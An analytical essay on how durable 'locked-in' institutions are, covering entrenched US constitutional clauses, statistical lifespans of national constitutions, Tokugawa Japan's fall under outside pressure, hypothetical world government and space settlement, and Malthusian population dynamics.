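The constitutional ban on racial discrimination in voting remained law during the decades when southern officials evaded it. Drafters sometimes try to give a rule stronger protection by writing that it can never be repealed. Such a rule is permanent in principle, but in practice it is permanent only if people almost certainly won't change it, legally or by force. The United States has had one such rule since 1789. In 1861 it nearly adopted another to protect slavery, which was abolished within five years.

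### The Senate rule and the Corwin Amendment

Under Article V of the US Constitution, Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote of both houses, and the amendment takes effect once three-quarters of the states ratify it. The historian Jill Lepore has collected about 12,000 proposed amendments, according to *Laws of the Lands* (Reshanov, 2023), a University of Texas magazine article. Congress has sent only 33 to the states, which have ratified 27, according to *Article V* (2022) in Constitution Annotated, an official commentary.

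Article V also protected two subjects from amendment. Until 1808, no amendment could touch the clauses that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves or levying certain taxes on land and slaves. The other protection is that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate, where every state has two senators, without its consent. Two delegates, Roger Sherman and Gouverneur Morris, proposed the Senate rule two days before the signing of the Constitution, and the convention accepted it without debate. The Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* points out that the first protection was absolute but temporary, while the second is permanent but a state can waive it. The temporary protection lasted its full term, and Congress banned the import of slaves from 1 January 1808, the first day it could.

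The Corwin Amendment was a late attempt to keep the slave states in the Union. Its text, reprinted in the textbook *American Constitutionalism*, would have barred any amendment that let Congress abolish or interfere with a state's "domestic institutions", including that of people "held to labor or service". DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site, describes it as an attempt to sustain slavery with an unamendable amendment. Both houses of Congress passed it by the required two-thirds just before Abraham Lincoln took office in March 1861. Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making the guarantee "express and irrevocable". A few states ratified it, but the Civil War began before enough had done so, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery instead.

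The Corwin Amendment never took effect, so we can't tell from its failure how well it would have held if ratified. It probably wouldn't have saved slavery after the South lost the war. Eight of the 27 states whose votes ratified the Thirteenth Amendment were former Confederate states, which wanted federal troops to leave and their members of Congress to return. If the North could get those states to abolish slavery, it could presumably have got them to repeal the Corwin Amendment first.

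The Senate rule has never faced a comparable test. No army has had a reason to overturn it, and the states that benefit from it can block most legal attempts to do so. The rule's age is good evidence that it is hard to remove through ordinary politics, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to it in a civil war.

### A fixed rule and a changing balance of power

The rule that each state gets the same vote in the Senate has not changed since 1789, but it now gives small states more power relative to their population. In the 1790 census, Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, excluding the district that later became Kentucky. In the 2020 census, California had almost 69 times as many people as Wyoming.

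| | 1790 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Population of the largest state divided by that of the smallest | 12.7 | 68.5 |
| One state's share of the Senate | 7.7% | 2% |
| Smallest share of the population whose states could hold a Senate majority | 27% | 18% |

The 1790 figures include enslaved people, who were about 39% of Virginia's population. Virginia had about nine times as many free people as Delaware.

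Each state's share of the Senate has fallen because there are now 50 states instead of 13. A single small state therefore matters less than Delaware did, but small states as a group can now outvote a larger part of the population. This happened without an amendment to Article V, as people moved and Congress admitted new states by ordinary majorities. In 1889 Congress split the Dakota Territory into two states, which doubled the number of senators its inhabitants would have.

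The people who control a state's vote have changed too. State legislatures chose senators until 1913, when the Seventeenth Amendment gave the choice to voters. The institution has been as stable as any in American politics, but the distribution of power under it has shifted several times, so the Senate's rule could be locked in without fixing who gains from it.

### Ways around an unamendable rule

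The rule giving each state an equal vote in the Senate may be less permanent than it looks, even on paper. *Constitution Annotated* notes that scholars dispute whether Article V prevents amendments that would take away a state's equal vote without its consent. One problem is that Article V protects the equal vote but does not say that this protection cannot be amended. According to the encyclopedia entry *Article Five of the United States Constitution*, the law professor Richard Albert therefore thinks a "double amendment" would work, in which the states first repeal the protection and then change the Senate.

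Each step would need 38 of the 50 states. If seats followed population at the 2020 census, 17 states would gain senators and the other 33 would lose influence, so at least 21 of those 33 would have to vote for the change. If Albert is right, the rule isn't permanent in principle, but it would still be close to permanent in practice, because reversing it would depend almost entirely on persuading people to give up power.

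An amendment could also leave every state its two senators but take away the Senate's powers. Britain did something similar in 1911, when Parliament ended the House of Lords' veto over most legislation without removing any lords. Such an amendment would comply with the wording of Article V, but small states would have good reason to oppose it, and lawyers would argue about whether it was an evasion.

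Other constitutions close Albert's loophole by also protecting the clause that bans amendment. The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one term and banned amendments to that limit and to the article containing the ban. This left no legal way to amend the limit, but judges could still decide what the law was. In 2015 the supreme court set aside the ban on re-election, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later.

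People can also discard the whole document. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, took effect in 1781. They declared the Union "perpetual" and required every state legislature to approve any change. The delegates who met in 1787 to revise them instead wrote a new constitution that needed the approval of only nine states to take effect. The new government began work in 1789, eight years after the Articles took effect, although North Carolina and Rhode Island had not yet joined.

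Yet the states' equal vote survived this change. Under the Articles each state had one vote in Congress, so the principle is older than the constitution that now protects it. Some of a constitution's rules can therefore remain after it is replaced, which matters when measuring how long institutions last.

### How long constitutions last

The best evidence on how long constitutions last comes from a record that Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton built of constitutions in every independent state since 1789. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) counts 792 constitutional systems up to 2006, of which 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. By 2023 the record had grown to 799 constitutions and 2,999 amendments, according to Reshanov. To code the contents, two graduate students independently read each text and answered about 650 questions on it, and Elkins and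 Ginsburg settled the differences.

In this study, a constitution ends when another replaces it or a government formally suspends it. Politicians can change it as much as they like and it still counts as the same constitution, provided they follow its existing amendment procedure. This rule is clear and usually tracks the amount of change. Across 92 features, a new constitution correlates at 0.53 with the one it replaced, compared with 0.98 for a constitution before and after a year with amendments. But South Korea has rewritten its constitution several times through formal amendment, and Afghanistan adopted a "new" one in 1990 with only minor changes.

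Averaging the lifespans of constitutions that have ended gives too low a figure, because it leaves out the long-lasting ones still in force. Suppose one constitution lasted 10 years, another lasted 20, and a third is 30 years old and still in force. The first two average 15 years, but the third has already lasted twice as long and nobody knows when it will end. To include such cases, Elkins and colleagues used survival analysis, a method from medical research. For each age, they calculated what share of the constitutions that reached it ended in the following year. Multiplying the shares that survived each year up to a given age gives the chance of reaching that age. The 30-year-old constitution counts as a survivor up to 30 and then drops out of the calculation.

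In the 2007 version, about 7% of constitutions lasted less than two years, half had ended by 18 years, and 19% reached 50. The average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. Constitutions have not become more durable over time, as the average lifespan was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 since.

The best-known figure, 19 years, comes from the book that followed in 2009, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. According to the publisher's description, only half of constitutions last longer than that. The final chapter, *Conclusion* (2012) in the online edition, gives 19 years as their predicted life expectancy and notes that Thomas Jefferson had proposed the same number. Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because by then most of the adults alive at its adoption would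 be dead and the living should not have to obey the dead.

The calculations below use 19 years as the median lifespan, or half-life, rather than the life expectancy. If the yearly risk of a constitution ending never changed, a median of 19 years would imply a life expectancy of about 27.

### What predicts survival

Elkins and colleagues argue that the main threat to a constitution is an ambitious president or prime minister who sees it as an obstacle. Such a leader can obey it, change it legally, or get rid of it. Their theory predicts that a constitution will last longer if other people will defend it and if it is easy to adapt.

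Ease of amendment had one of the largest effects they found. They estimated how easy each constitution was to amend from its rules, such as how many bodies must approve a change and by what majority. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than the mean had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, which implies a risk of ending of about 0.7% a year. For one that was harder to amend by the same margin, the chance fell to 13% and the yearly risk rose to about 4%. Letting courts review laws against the constitution cut the yearly risk by roughly 40%. Public ratification helped constitutions last in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum is little evidence of what people accept. Longer constitutions lasted slightly longer than short ones, which they hadn't expected.

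A coup roughly doubled the risk of replacement, defeat in war raised it by about half, and new constitutions in neighbouring countries also increased it. Still, more than half of constitutions survived major shocks. *An Epidemiological Analysis of Constitutional Mortality*, the chapter on mortality in Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), compares the effect of design to that of motorcycle helmets, which cut deaths among riders by 39%.

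These are correlations across countries that chose their own rules. A country with calm politics may be more willing to adopt an easy amendment procedure, and its constitution may last because of the calm rather than the procedure. The US Constitution doesn't fit the theory well, since it is very hard to amend and is the oldest in the data. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, compare it to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who smoked until she was 117 and died at 122, and don't recommend either as a model. The US Constitution may have lasted partly because American judges have reinterpreted it so often that formal amendment was less necessary.

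Flexible constitutions last longer because their contents can change, so a constitution's long life is weak evidence that any particular rule in it is locked in. In the roughly 15 years before 2007, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who wanted to stay in office had their constitutions amended to allow re-election. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, whose legislatures opposed them, replaced theirs. All five presidents overcame the limit on their terms, but in the data, three constitutions survived and two ended.

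A constitution's lifespan is also weak evidence of how long a regime lasts. Pinochet's 1980 constitution remained in force, with major amendments, after Chile became a democracy. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions from 1844 on, more than any other country, yet Elkins and colleagues describe its regime as authoritarian throughout.

Elkins told Reshanov that constitutions last mainly because citizens revere them, know the rules and will act if a leader breaks them. On his theory, a written limit helps because each citizen can see from it what the others will regard as a violation, so people who would be afraid to resist alone can expect others to join them. If that is right, declaring a provision permanent does little to preserve it unless the declaration makes people more willing to defend it.

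### From a half-life to a yearly risk

If a constitution's hazard rate, its chance of ending in the next year, is always h, its chance of lasting t years is

(1 − h)^t

If a constitution has the same chance h of ending each year, a half-life of 19 years means that (1 − h)^19 = 1/2, so h is about 3.6%. At that rate, its chance of lasting 100 years is about 2.6%, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in seven quadrillion. Small differences in h greatly change the odds of lasting over long periods.

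| Period | Yearly hazard for a 50% chance of lasting | Yearly hazard for a 90% chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 1 million years | 0.7 in a million | 0.1 in a million |

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a constitution would need a yearly risk of ending about 50,000 times lower than the historical one. A rule with a 0.1% risk of ending each year would seem almost unshakeable to anyone living under it, but it would have no realistic chance of lasting a hundred thousand years.

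No historical record is long enough to show that a hazard is low enough for the longer periods. The Senate rule has survived without interruption for about 237 years. It would have had about a 5% chance of doing so with a hazard of 1.3% a year, so the record can't rule out a hazard almost that high. At 1.3% a year, its chance of surviving another century would be only about 27%. Showing with similar confidence that a hazard is below 0.7 in a million a year would take more than four million years of observation. A claim that an institution will last a million years therefore has to rest on an argument about how it would prevent change.

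The figure of 3.6% is also only a rough average. The 2007 model covers 571 replacements in 12,454 country-years, or about 4.6% a year. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a post by Elkins on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, quotes a lower estimate from the book, in which the hazard peaks at about 2.7% a year at age 15 and falls to about 2% by age 50. These numbers don't fit a half-life of 19 years. If the hazard never exceeded 2.7%, at least 59% of constitutions would last 19 years, rather than half. The lower estimate may describe a constitution in average circumstances, while the half-life describes all the constitutions that existed. The chance of lasting a century is about 1% at a constant 4.6% a year and 13% at a constant 2%.

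How the risk changes with age is also uncertain. In the 2007 version, it peaked around ages 10 and 35 and began to settle only near 50. Too few constitutions have lasted beyond that age to say much about the risk after it. Sweden's lasted 165 years before it was replaced in 1974.

### Why older things can be safer

Constitutions can appear to become safer with age even if none of them does, because the fragile ones tend to end first. Suppose half of all constitutions have a constant hazard of 10% a year and the other half a constant 1%. The average hazard is 5.5% in the first year. After 20 years most of the fragile ones have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 2.2%. After 50 years it is 1.1%.

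Sorting could explain much of the decline that Elkins and colleagues found, since countries differ so widely. Age itself may also protect a constitution, because people learn its rules, build parties and careers around them, and come to revere it. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. The difference matters for lock-in because entrenchment can make a fragile arrangement sturdy, whereas sorting only shows which constitutions were sturdy from the start.

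MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government uses 10 secure years to secure 20 more, and those to secure another 40, depends on entrenchment. MacAskill (2025) adds in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that shallow control can deepen in the same way. A group might at first secure only its own position and fix particular laws or values later. Nobody needs a grand plan at the start, so the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to hold power indefinitely.

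He also suggests, in the Forethought essay, that the American founders may turn out to have done something like this with values. They wrote liberal principles into the Constitution, which helped those principles survive in a changed but recognisable form for 250 years. If the United States came to dominate a world with artificial general intelligence, and used that technology to build institutions that enforced those principles, the founders would have steered the very long-term future in a direction they would have liked. That outcome would require several further developments, and because the principles have changed, people could dispute whether they are still the same values.

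### When a falling risk is enough

Whether MacAskill's world government lasts depends on how fast its risk of ending falls from one stage to the next. The table compares three invented patterns of risk over ten stages, twenty stages (about 10.5 million years) and an unlimited number of stages.

| Chance of failing at each stage | Survives 10 stages | Survives 20 stages | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
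| 10% every time | 35% | 12% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the first row, the yearly hazard declines because each stage is twice as long as the last but carries the same 10% risk. That risk is about 1% a year over 10 years and about 0.5% a year over 20. An institution can therefore become steadily safer and still be certain to fall eventually, because its overall chance of survival shrinks by a tenth with every stage.

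The second and third rows start out alike and differ only in how quickly the later risks shrink. Whether a government can last forever depends on whether its chances of failure, added up over all the stages, come to a finite total. In the second row, one tenth plus one twentieth plus one thirtieth and so on grows without limit, though very slowly, so the government is bound to fall some day. In the third row, one tenth plus one twentieth plus one fortieth and so on never exceeds one fifth, so the government will probably last forever if it gets through its first few stages.

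But strict permanence is a poor standard for most purposes. The government in the second row has a 69% chance of lasting ten million years. Anyone living under it would have good reason to call it locked in, and Finnveden and colleagues, whose standard is millions of years, would presumably agree. The practical question is how much the risk falls in the first few stages, when most failures happen.

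Constitutions do not seem to have reached escape velocity. Even the first row's pattern requires the yearly hazard to fall roughly in inverse proportion to age, so a hazard of 27 per 1,000 at age 15 would have to drop to about 8 per 1,000 at age 50. The book's estimate at 50 is 20 per 1,000. The comparison covers a short stretch of life and mixes many countries, but it is still a reason to doubt that ordinary political entrenchment reinforces itself strongly enough to reach escape velocity. MacAskill's case rests on future technologies that would give rulers much better tools than any past government had.

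The third row also requires the yearly risk of failure to fall to a quarter of its previous level at each stage, because the chance of failure over a whole stage halves while the stage doubles in length. By the twentieth stage, the yearly risk would be about one in 27 trillion. The government would have to be that safe from natural disasters and its own mistakes as well as from rebellion. If an outside danger added a constant risk of one in a million a year, the chance of completing all twenty stages would drop from 81% to about 0.002%.

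It isn't obvious that the process should speed up. A government that wants to keep power has the same aim at every stage, and more power helps it get more. MacAskill also applies the idea to a hopeful case, in which the leading country calls a one-month convention to write a constitution for the whole world. The delegates might adopt a temporary constitution for a year, then renegotiate, taking longer each time if they need to. In a comment on the post, Jacob Watts objects that the participants' motives also change in this case, so there is less reason to expect each period to lead to a longer one. He adds that a series of increasingly long temporary constitutions could itself gradually lead to lock-in.

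## Tokugawa Japan and the difference between local and global lock-in

Unlike MacAskill's world government, which has no foreign enemies, every real government has had neighbours, so an order that nobody inside can change may still fall because of people outside. Japan shows how much outsiders can matter. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed in the emperor's name from 1603 to 1868, faced no serious threat for two centuries after they put down a rebellion in 1638. Four American warships arrived in July 1853, and the regime fell within fifteen years.

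### How the shoguns controlled the country

Tokugawa Ieyasu, the first shogun of his line, defeated a coalition of rival lords in 1600. He and his successors left the regional lords in charge of their own lands and soldiers but made rebellion dangerous and hard to afford. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inventing the Samurai*, more than 260 lords kept compounds in Edo, now Tokyo, and attended the shogun there every other year, while their wives and heirs lived in the city permanently. The families were in effect hostages, and the travel and second household used up money that could have paid for an army.

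The shogunate also restricted foreign contact, which could have given a hostile lord weapons or allies. Vaporis (2012), in *Regulating Foreign Relations*, translates the main orders. A 1635 order set the death penalty for Japanese people who went abroad or returned after living there, and offered rewards for informing on Christians. A 1639 order banned Portuguese ships because their crews had been smuggling in missionaries.

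Historians later called these the "closed country" edicts, a name Vaporis considers misleading. The shogunate expelled the Portuguese only after the Dutch assured it they could replace the lost trade, and trade with China and Korea then grew. *Japan in East Asian History* describes four "portals" to the outside world. The shogunate ran Nagasaki itself and left relations with the Ryukyu Islands, Korea and the Ainu people of the north to the lords of Satsuma, Tsushima and Matsumae. *A History of Japan, 1582–1941* says other accounts have exaggerated the trade through Tsushima. Either way, Japan was not closed to foreign trade, but the shogun chose the very few Japanese who could deal with foreigners.

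The reasons for the restrictions changed over time. In the 1630s they were a precaution against missionaries and well-armed lords. An 1825 order, translated in the Japan Society's *No Second Thought Decree*, required officials to send away any ship that was not Chinese, Korean, Okinawan or Dutch. By the mid-nineteenth century, Vaporis says, officials were calling isolation "ancestral law". The rule had become something close to a value, much as Hodgson's account of habit would predict.

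### Whether Japan gave up guns

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the English professor Noel Perrin claimed that the Japanese stopped using guns for over two hundred years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden and colleagues cite the geographer Jared Diamond for a similar claim, that isolated Japan almost completely suppressed guns and took them up again after the American fleet came. If true, this would be an example of outsiders undoing a local lock-in.

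Specialist historians reject the claim that Tokugawa Japan gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their evidence, much of it from local gun counts. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had over 1,000 guns and warriors had only 200. The villages on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns among 955 households in 1745, and 586 guns in 1836. Villagers used them mainly to hunt and to protect crops. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García 2026) also finds that guns were common and that their role depended on the owner. Warriors displayed theirs in processions and hunts, which *Displaying authority* (Lauro 2012) studies in detail.

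Shooting at people did decline. Enomoto reports an informal understanding that lords and villagers would not use guns against each other, and villagers who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals. The arms industry also shrank. Gunsmiths in Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but about 500 a year by around 1700. The Japanese had known about flintlocks since 1643, yet they kept the older matchlock, which needed a burning cord to fire.

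Japan kept its guns but largely stopped improving them, because with no wars to fight, nobody had much reason to pay for better ones. This supports a narrower version of the argument in the Forethought paper, since the shoguns had been able to suspend military competition only within Japan.

### Foreign ships and domestic enemies

In 1846 the shogunate turned away James Biddle, an American commodore who came with two warships and orders to avoid a conflict. Seven years later, Matthew Perry made clear that he might use force, and his four ships threw the shogunate into turmoil, according to *Tokugawa Foreign Relations*. Within months it lifted its ban of over two centuries on building ocean-going ships. It signed a diplomatic treaty with the United States in 1854 and a full commercial treaty in 1858.

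The shogun's Japanese enemies, rather than the Americans, removed him from power, but the foreign threat helped them. In 1862 the shogunate reduced the lords' attendance in Edo and let their families go home, partly so that the lords could spend more on coastal defence. It thereby lost its hostages and much of its control over the lords' finances. Satsuma and Chōshū, two powerful western domains, obtained modern rifles from foreign merchants and formed an alliance in 1866. Chōshū fought off the shogun's army that summer, and in January 1868 the allies took control of the imperial court and declared the shogunate abolished.

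The regime already had serious problems at home. The shogunate and many of the lords had been short of money for decades, and a famine in the 1830s set off riots. In a 2006 paper, the historian David Howell argues that conflict was endemic in mid-nineteenth-century Japan, and that everyday quarrels over things like access to resources fed a deeper anger than the famous crises did. Enomoto adds that the growth of a commercial economy left more people without land, some of whom became armed outlaws.

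Neither explanation is enough by itself. In 1837, during the famine, a former police official led a revolt in Osaka. It collapsed within a day, and the shogunate lasted another thirty years. China's Qing dynasty lost a war to Britain in 1842 and had to open its ports, yet it ruled until 1912, so foreign warships don't always bring down a regime within fifteen years. Weakness at home probably explains why the shogunate fell so easily, and the fleet probably explains why it fell when it did. Without Perry it might have survived decades longer, but it would still have been poor, and the lords would have kept their own armies.

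The parts of the order also ended at different times. The shogunate lifted the ban on foreign travel in 1866. The Tokugawa family lost power in 1868, but the new government kept the ban on Christianity until 1873.

### Conquest, example and exit

Outsiders can disturb a local order by conquering it or threatening to, by showing its people a better way to live, or by giving them somewhere else to move or to put their money.

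| Outside force | What it acts on first | How rulers can resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest or the threat of it | Power | Armies, allies and concessions |
| A visible better example | Values | Censorship and travel bans |
| Exit by people or capital | Institutions | Closed borders, or better terms for those who stay |

Conquest is the most direct way for outsiders to end a local lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues mention the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it. But replacing the rulers doesn't necessarily change what people value, and in China the conquerors usually came to sponsor Confucian learning. The threat of conquest also affects institutions, because rulers reorganise to meet it. The shogunate changed its rules on shipbuilding and attendance without fighting the Americans.

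One society can change another by example, without force. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer societies were obviously "richer and happier". This requires that people can see the other society and that it looks better by standards they already hold. Very few Japanese could make the comparison before 1853. *Tokugawa Foreign Relations* describes knowledge of the West as confined to a tiny school of "Dutch Learning", mostly in Nagasaki. After 1868, leading members of the new government spent more than a year touring America and Europe, and many returned convinced that Japan should copy much of what they had seen.

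The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm or a state can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). A ruler loses taxpayers, soldiers and skills when people leave, so a believable threat to leave can win better laws for those who stay. Capital can often leave faster than people. When Japan opened its ports to trade in 1859, gold was worth about five times its weight in silver there, compared with about fifteen times abroad. Foreign traders bought gold coins with silver and shipped them out until the shogunate recoined its money in 1860. The recoinage helped push up prices.

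Exit can also protect a regime, because those who leave might otherwise have led the opposition. In 1980 Cuba let about 125,000 people leave by boat, including many of its critics. Hirschman later found both effects in East Germany. For decades, emigration to the West had removed potential dissidents. In 1989 so many people left at once that those who remained came out to protest, and the regime fell within months. A ban on leaving, such as the shogunate's, therefore keeps critics in the country as well as taxpayers.

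### When there is no outside

A lock-in is global when nobody outside the society can conquer it, no other society is visible as an alternative, and its members have nowhere else to go. This definition is broader than the "global value lock-in" that Finnveden and colleagues define, because it can also apply to institutions and power.

A global order has no outsiders to overthrow it, but it can still be soft, because its own subjects may do so. Suppose a regime has a 0.1% chance each year of falling for internal reasons and a further 0.5% chance of falling because of outsiders. Its chance of lasting 265 years, as long as the Tokugawa shogunate, is about 20%. Without the outside risk, it would be 77%. But over ten thousand years, the internal risk alone would cut its chance of survival to about one in 22,000.

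World government is the most obvious way to remove outside pressure. It would face no foreign army or competing state, although provinces with different laws could still set examples for one another. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that any global institution could last longer because it has no competitors, even if no dictator runs it. No world government has ever existed, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence about the future, since the technology to govern the whole world has not existed for long.

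A world government could also begin as a local lock-in. A country might fix its constitution or creed at home and later become dominant because of its size, wealth or technology. Other states could then no longer disturb it, and a feature it adopted for local reasons would apply to the whole world. MacAskill thinks a rapid advance in AI could turn one country's small lead into this kind of dominance. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Japan, where the Tokugawa were one warrior house among many and the government of the whole country grew out of the way they had managed their own vassals.

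However, dominance often changes the country that achieves it. The Roman Republic's institutions had worked for a city but broke down after Rome conquered much of the Mediterranean. The Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, adopted the civil service examinations of the people they defeated. A local lock-in becomes global only if the locked-in feature survives both the country's rivals and its rise to dominance.

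### One creed under many rulers

Values could be globally locked in while power kept changing hands. If every country held the same creed, conquest would replace one ruler with another who shared it. Emigrants would find the same beliefs wherever they went, and no foreign society would show that people could live by different ones. Medieval western Europe came fairly close to this within its own borders. Its kings fought one another for centuries, but nearly all of them remained Catholic.

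This arrangement has a weakness that a world government lacks, since a single country that abandons the creed becomes an outside influence on all the others. If each of twenty countries has a 1% chance of abandoning the creed in any century, the chance that all twenty keep it is 82% over one century and only 13% over a thousand years. The true odds depend on how the others respond to a defector. They might invade and restore the creed, as the Soviet Union and its allies did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or they might start to copy the defector. On the other hand, a coup here would change policy in only one of the twenty countries, whereas a coup in a world government could change it everywhere.

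### A balance that nobody can overturn

Another possibility is what international relations scholars call defence dominance, in which territory is much easier and cheaper to hold than to take. Even weak states could then keep what they have. MacAskill argues that if this remained true until nothing important was left to invent, conquest might stop for good, and the initial division of territory and resources could last indefinitely. He acknowledges that defensive advantages have so far always been temporary. Castles and trenches both worked until attackers learned to overcome them.

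Defence dominance would lock in the distribution of power between blocs, but a bloc could still have revolutions within its borders. It would also remove only one of the three outside forces, foreign invasion. People could still see how their neighbours lived and could still emigrate, unless their rulers stopped them. If every bloc sealed its borders and censored foreign news, many local lock-ins would together cover the world. The people inside would be about as confined as under a world government, and foreign armies could not free them.

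MacAskill thinks widespread settlement of space could plausibly make defence dominance permanent. If a star system is very hard to capture, whoever gets it first can keep it. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins would hold nearly all resources from then on, while an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Trade or gifts could later change who holds what, but they would start from that initial division. He adds that the opportunity to settle space could come soon after a rapid advance in AI, because minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The argument for permanence depends on star systems being easy to defend against any possible weapon, which nobody can yet know.

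### Groups that can no longer be brought together

Space settlement could also lock in the opposite of a world government, as in the case from Finnveden and colleagues where groups set off in different directions and can never coordinate again because of the distances between them. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a proposal sent from one side to the other could take 100,000 years to arrive, and the reply just as long. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, groups in galaxies far enough apart would eventually be unable to exchange signals at all.

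This is a hard lock-in because no amount of money or goodwill could reverse it. Each group could still change its own values, or freeze them. No tyrant could ever rule all the groups, but no one could enforce a universal ban on slavery or a terrible weapon either. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant institution might protect its position partly by stopping others from leaving to colonise empty parts of space, which would also prevent this lock-in.

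If one of these groups is far enough from the others, it has no invaders to fear, but its people also can't get outside help, see how others live or join them. If its rulers control the nearby stars too, the lock-in is global for everyone born into it, even though it covers only part of the universe.

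## Malthusian economies and fixed goals that drive constant change

In a locked-in world, rulers, tools and customs could still change every generation while some goal or pattern stayed fixed. This dynamic lock-in is harder to notice than static lock-in, because the evidence for it is mainly that certain changes never happen. The best-known historical candidate is the Malthusian economy. For most of history, better technology seems to have increased the world's population without making people richer for long.

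### How a better plough leads to more people

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, described the mechanism in 1798. It needs only two conditions. Better-off people raise more surviving children, and because land is limited, each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the last. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, express this in two equations:

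income per worker = (AX/L)^α

children per worker = γ × income / ρ

Here A is the level of technology, X the amount of land, L the number of workers, and α a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much land matters in production. Parents spend a share γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ to raise. The population is steady when each worker raises one child, which happens when income equals ρ/γ. Technology doesn't appear in that expression, so it can't affect long-run income.

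Suppose α is 0.5, parents spend a fifth of their income on children, and a child costs 2. An income of 10 is then just enough for one child. If there are 100 workers and the product of technology and land (AX) is 10,000, each worker earns 10. Then better ploughs double AX to 20,000.

| Generation | Workers | Income per worker | Children per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new ploughs | 100 | 10 | 1 |
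| First with them | 100 | 14.1 | 1.41 |
| Second | 141 | 11.9 | 1.19 |
| Third | 168 | 10.9 | 1.09 |
| Fourth | 183 | 10.4 | 1.04 |
| Fifth | 192 | 10.2 | 1.02 |
| Eventually | 200 | 10 | 1 |

Each generation loses about half of the remaining gain. If a plague killed half of the final 200 workers, the survivors would earn 14.1 each, and the population would grow back to 200 along the same path, erasing the gain. Ashraf and Galor give the Black Death as an example.

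Steady invention would raise income only a little. If AX grew by 2% every generation, income would settle at 10.2. To keep it at 12, AX would have to grow by 20% every generation. But income would also settle at 12 without new inventions if parents spent a sixth of their income on children instead of a fifth. The population would then level off at about 139.

The lock-in was soft because people could have become richer by having fewer children. But a family that did so alone would have given up children it wanted and left everyone else with only slightly more land. The fixed income results from what many families do, even if none of them wants it, and is not itself a value, a rule or a ruler.

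### Evidence from the years 1, 1000 and 1500

If Malthus was right, the more advanced societies of the past should have been more crowded than others but no richer. Ashraf and Galor tested this with estimates of population and income for the territories of today's countries. They used the time since most people in each territory had taken up farming as a stand-in for technology, because societies that farmed earlier had longer to develop writing, metalwork and transport. They measured land quality from soil, temperature and the share of land fit for crops, and they allowed for differences in latitude, continent and access to water.

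The table gives the estimated effects of farming having begun 1% longer ago, and of land being 1% more productive, in the countries with income figures.

| Year | Countries | Longer farming: density | Longer farming: income | Better land: density | Better land: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | +1.01% | +0.11% | +0.68% | 0.00% |
| 1000 | 26 | +0.83% | +0.07% | +0.36% | −0.02% |
| 1500 | 31 | +1.34% | +0.16% | +0.58% | +0.04% |

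All the effects on density are statistically significant, and none of the effects on income are. With so few countries, the lack of significance doesn't show that the effect on income was zero. The estimate of 0.16% for 1500 has a standard error of 0.14, so it is compatible with a true effect of 0.4%, though even that would be less than a third of the effect on density.

Early farming and dense population might also have had a common cause. To check, Ashraf and Galor used the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species in each region, which should have affected later population only by making farming start earlier. In 96 countries, this raised the estimated effect on density in 1500 to 2.08%. They couldn't do the same for income because too few countries had figures.

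Migration could produce a similar pattern without Malthus's mechanism. If workers moved freely to wherever wages were highest, advanced regions would fill up until wages were equal everywhere. But each improvement in technology would raise wages a little in every region. Ashraf and Galor therefore compared changes over time. Places whose technology had advanced more between 1000 BC and AD 1 had faster population growth over the next thousand years. Their incomes grew no faster than elsewhere, and incomes did not rise overall.

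### Doubts about the figures

The population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls their estimates for most countries before 1500 little more than guesses. They gave 35% of countries the same figure for population growth between the years 1 and 1000. They also tended to estimate a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had, so a finding that advanced economies had dense populations may partly repeat their assumptions. Ashraf and Galor point to a US Census Bureau comparison that seems to support the atlas, but Guinnane replies that it covers only world totals, which agree largely because of how they were constructed.

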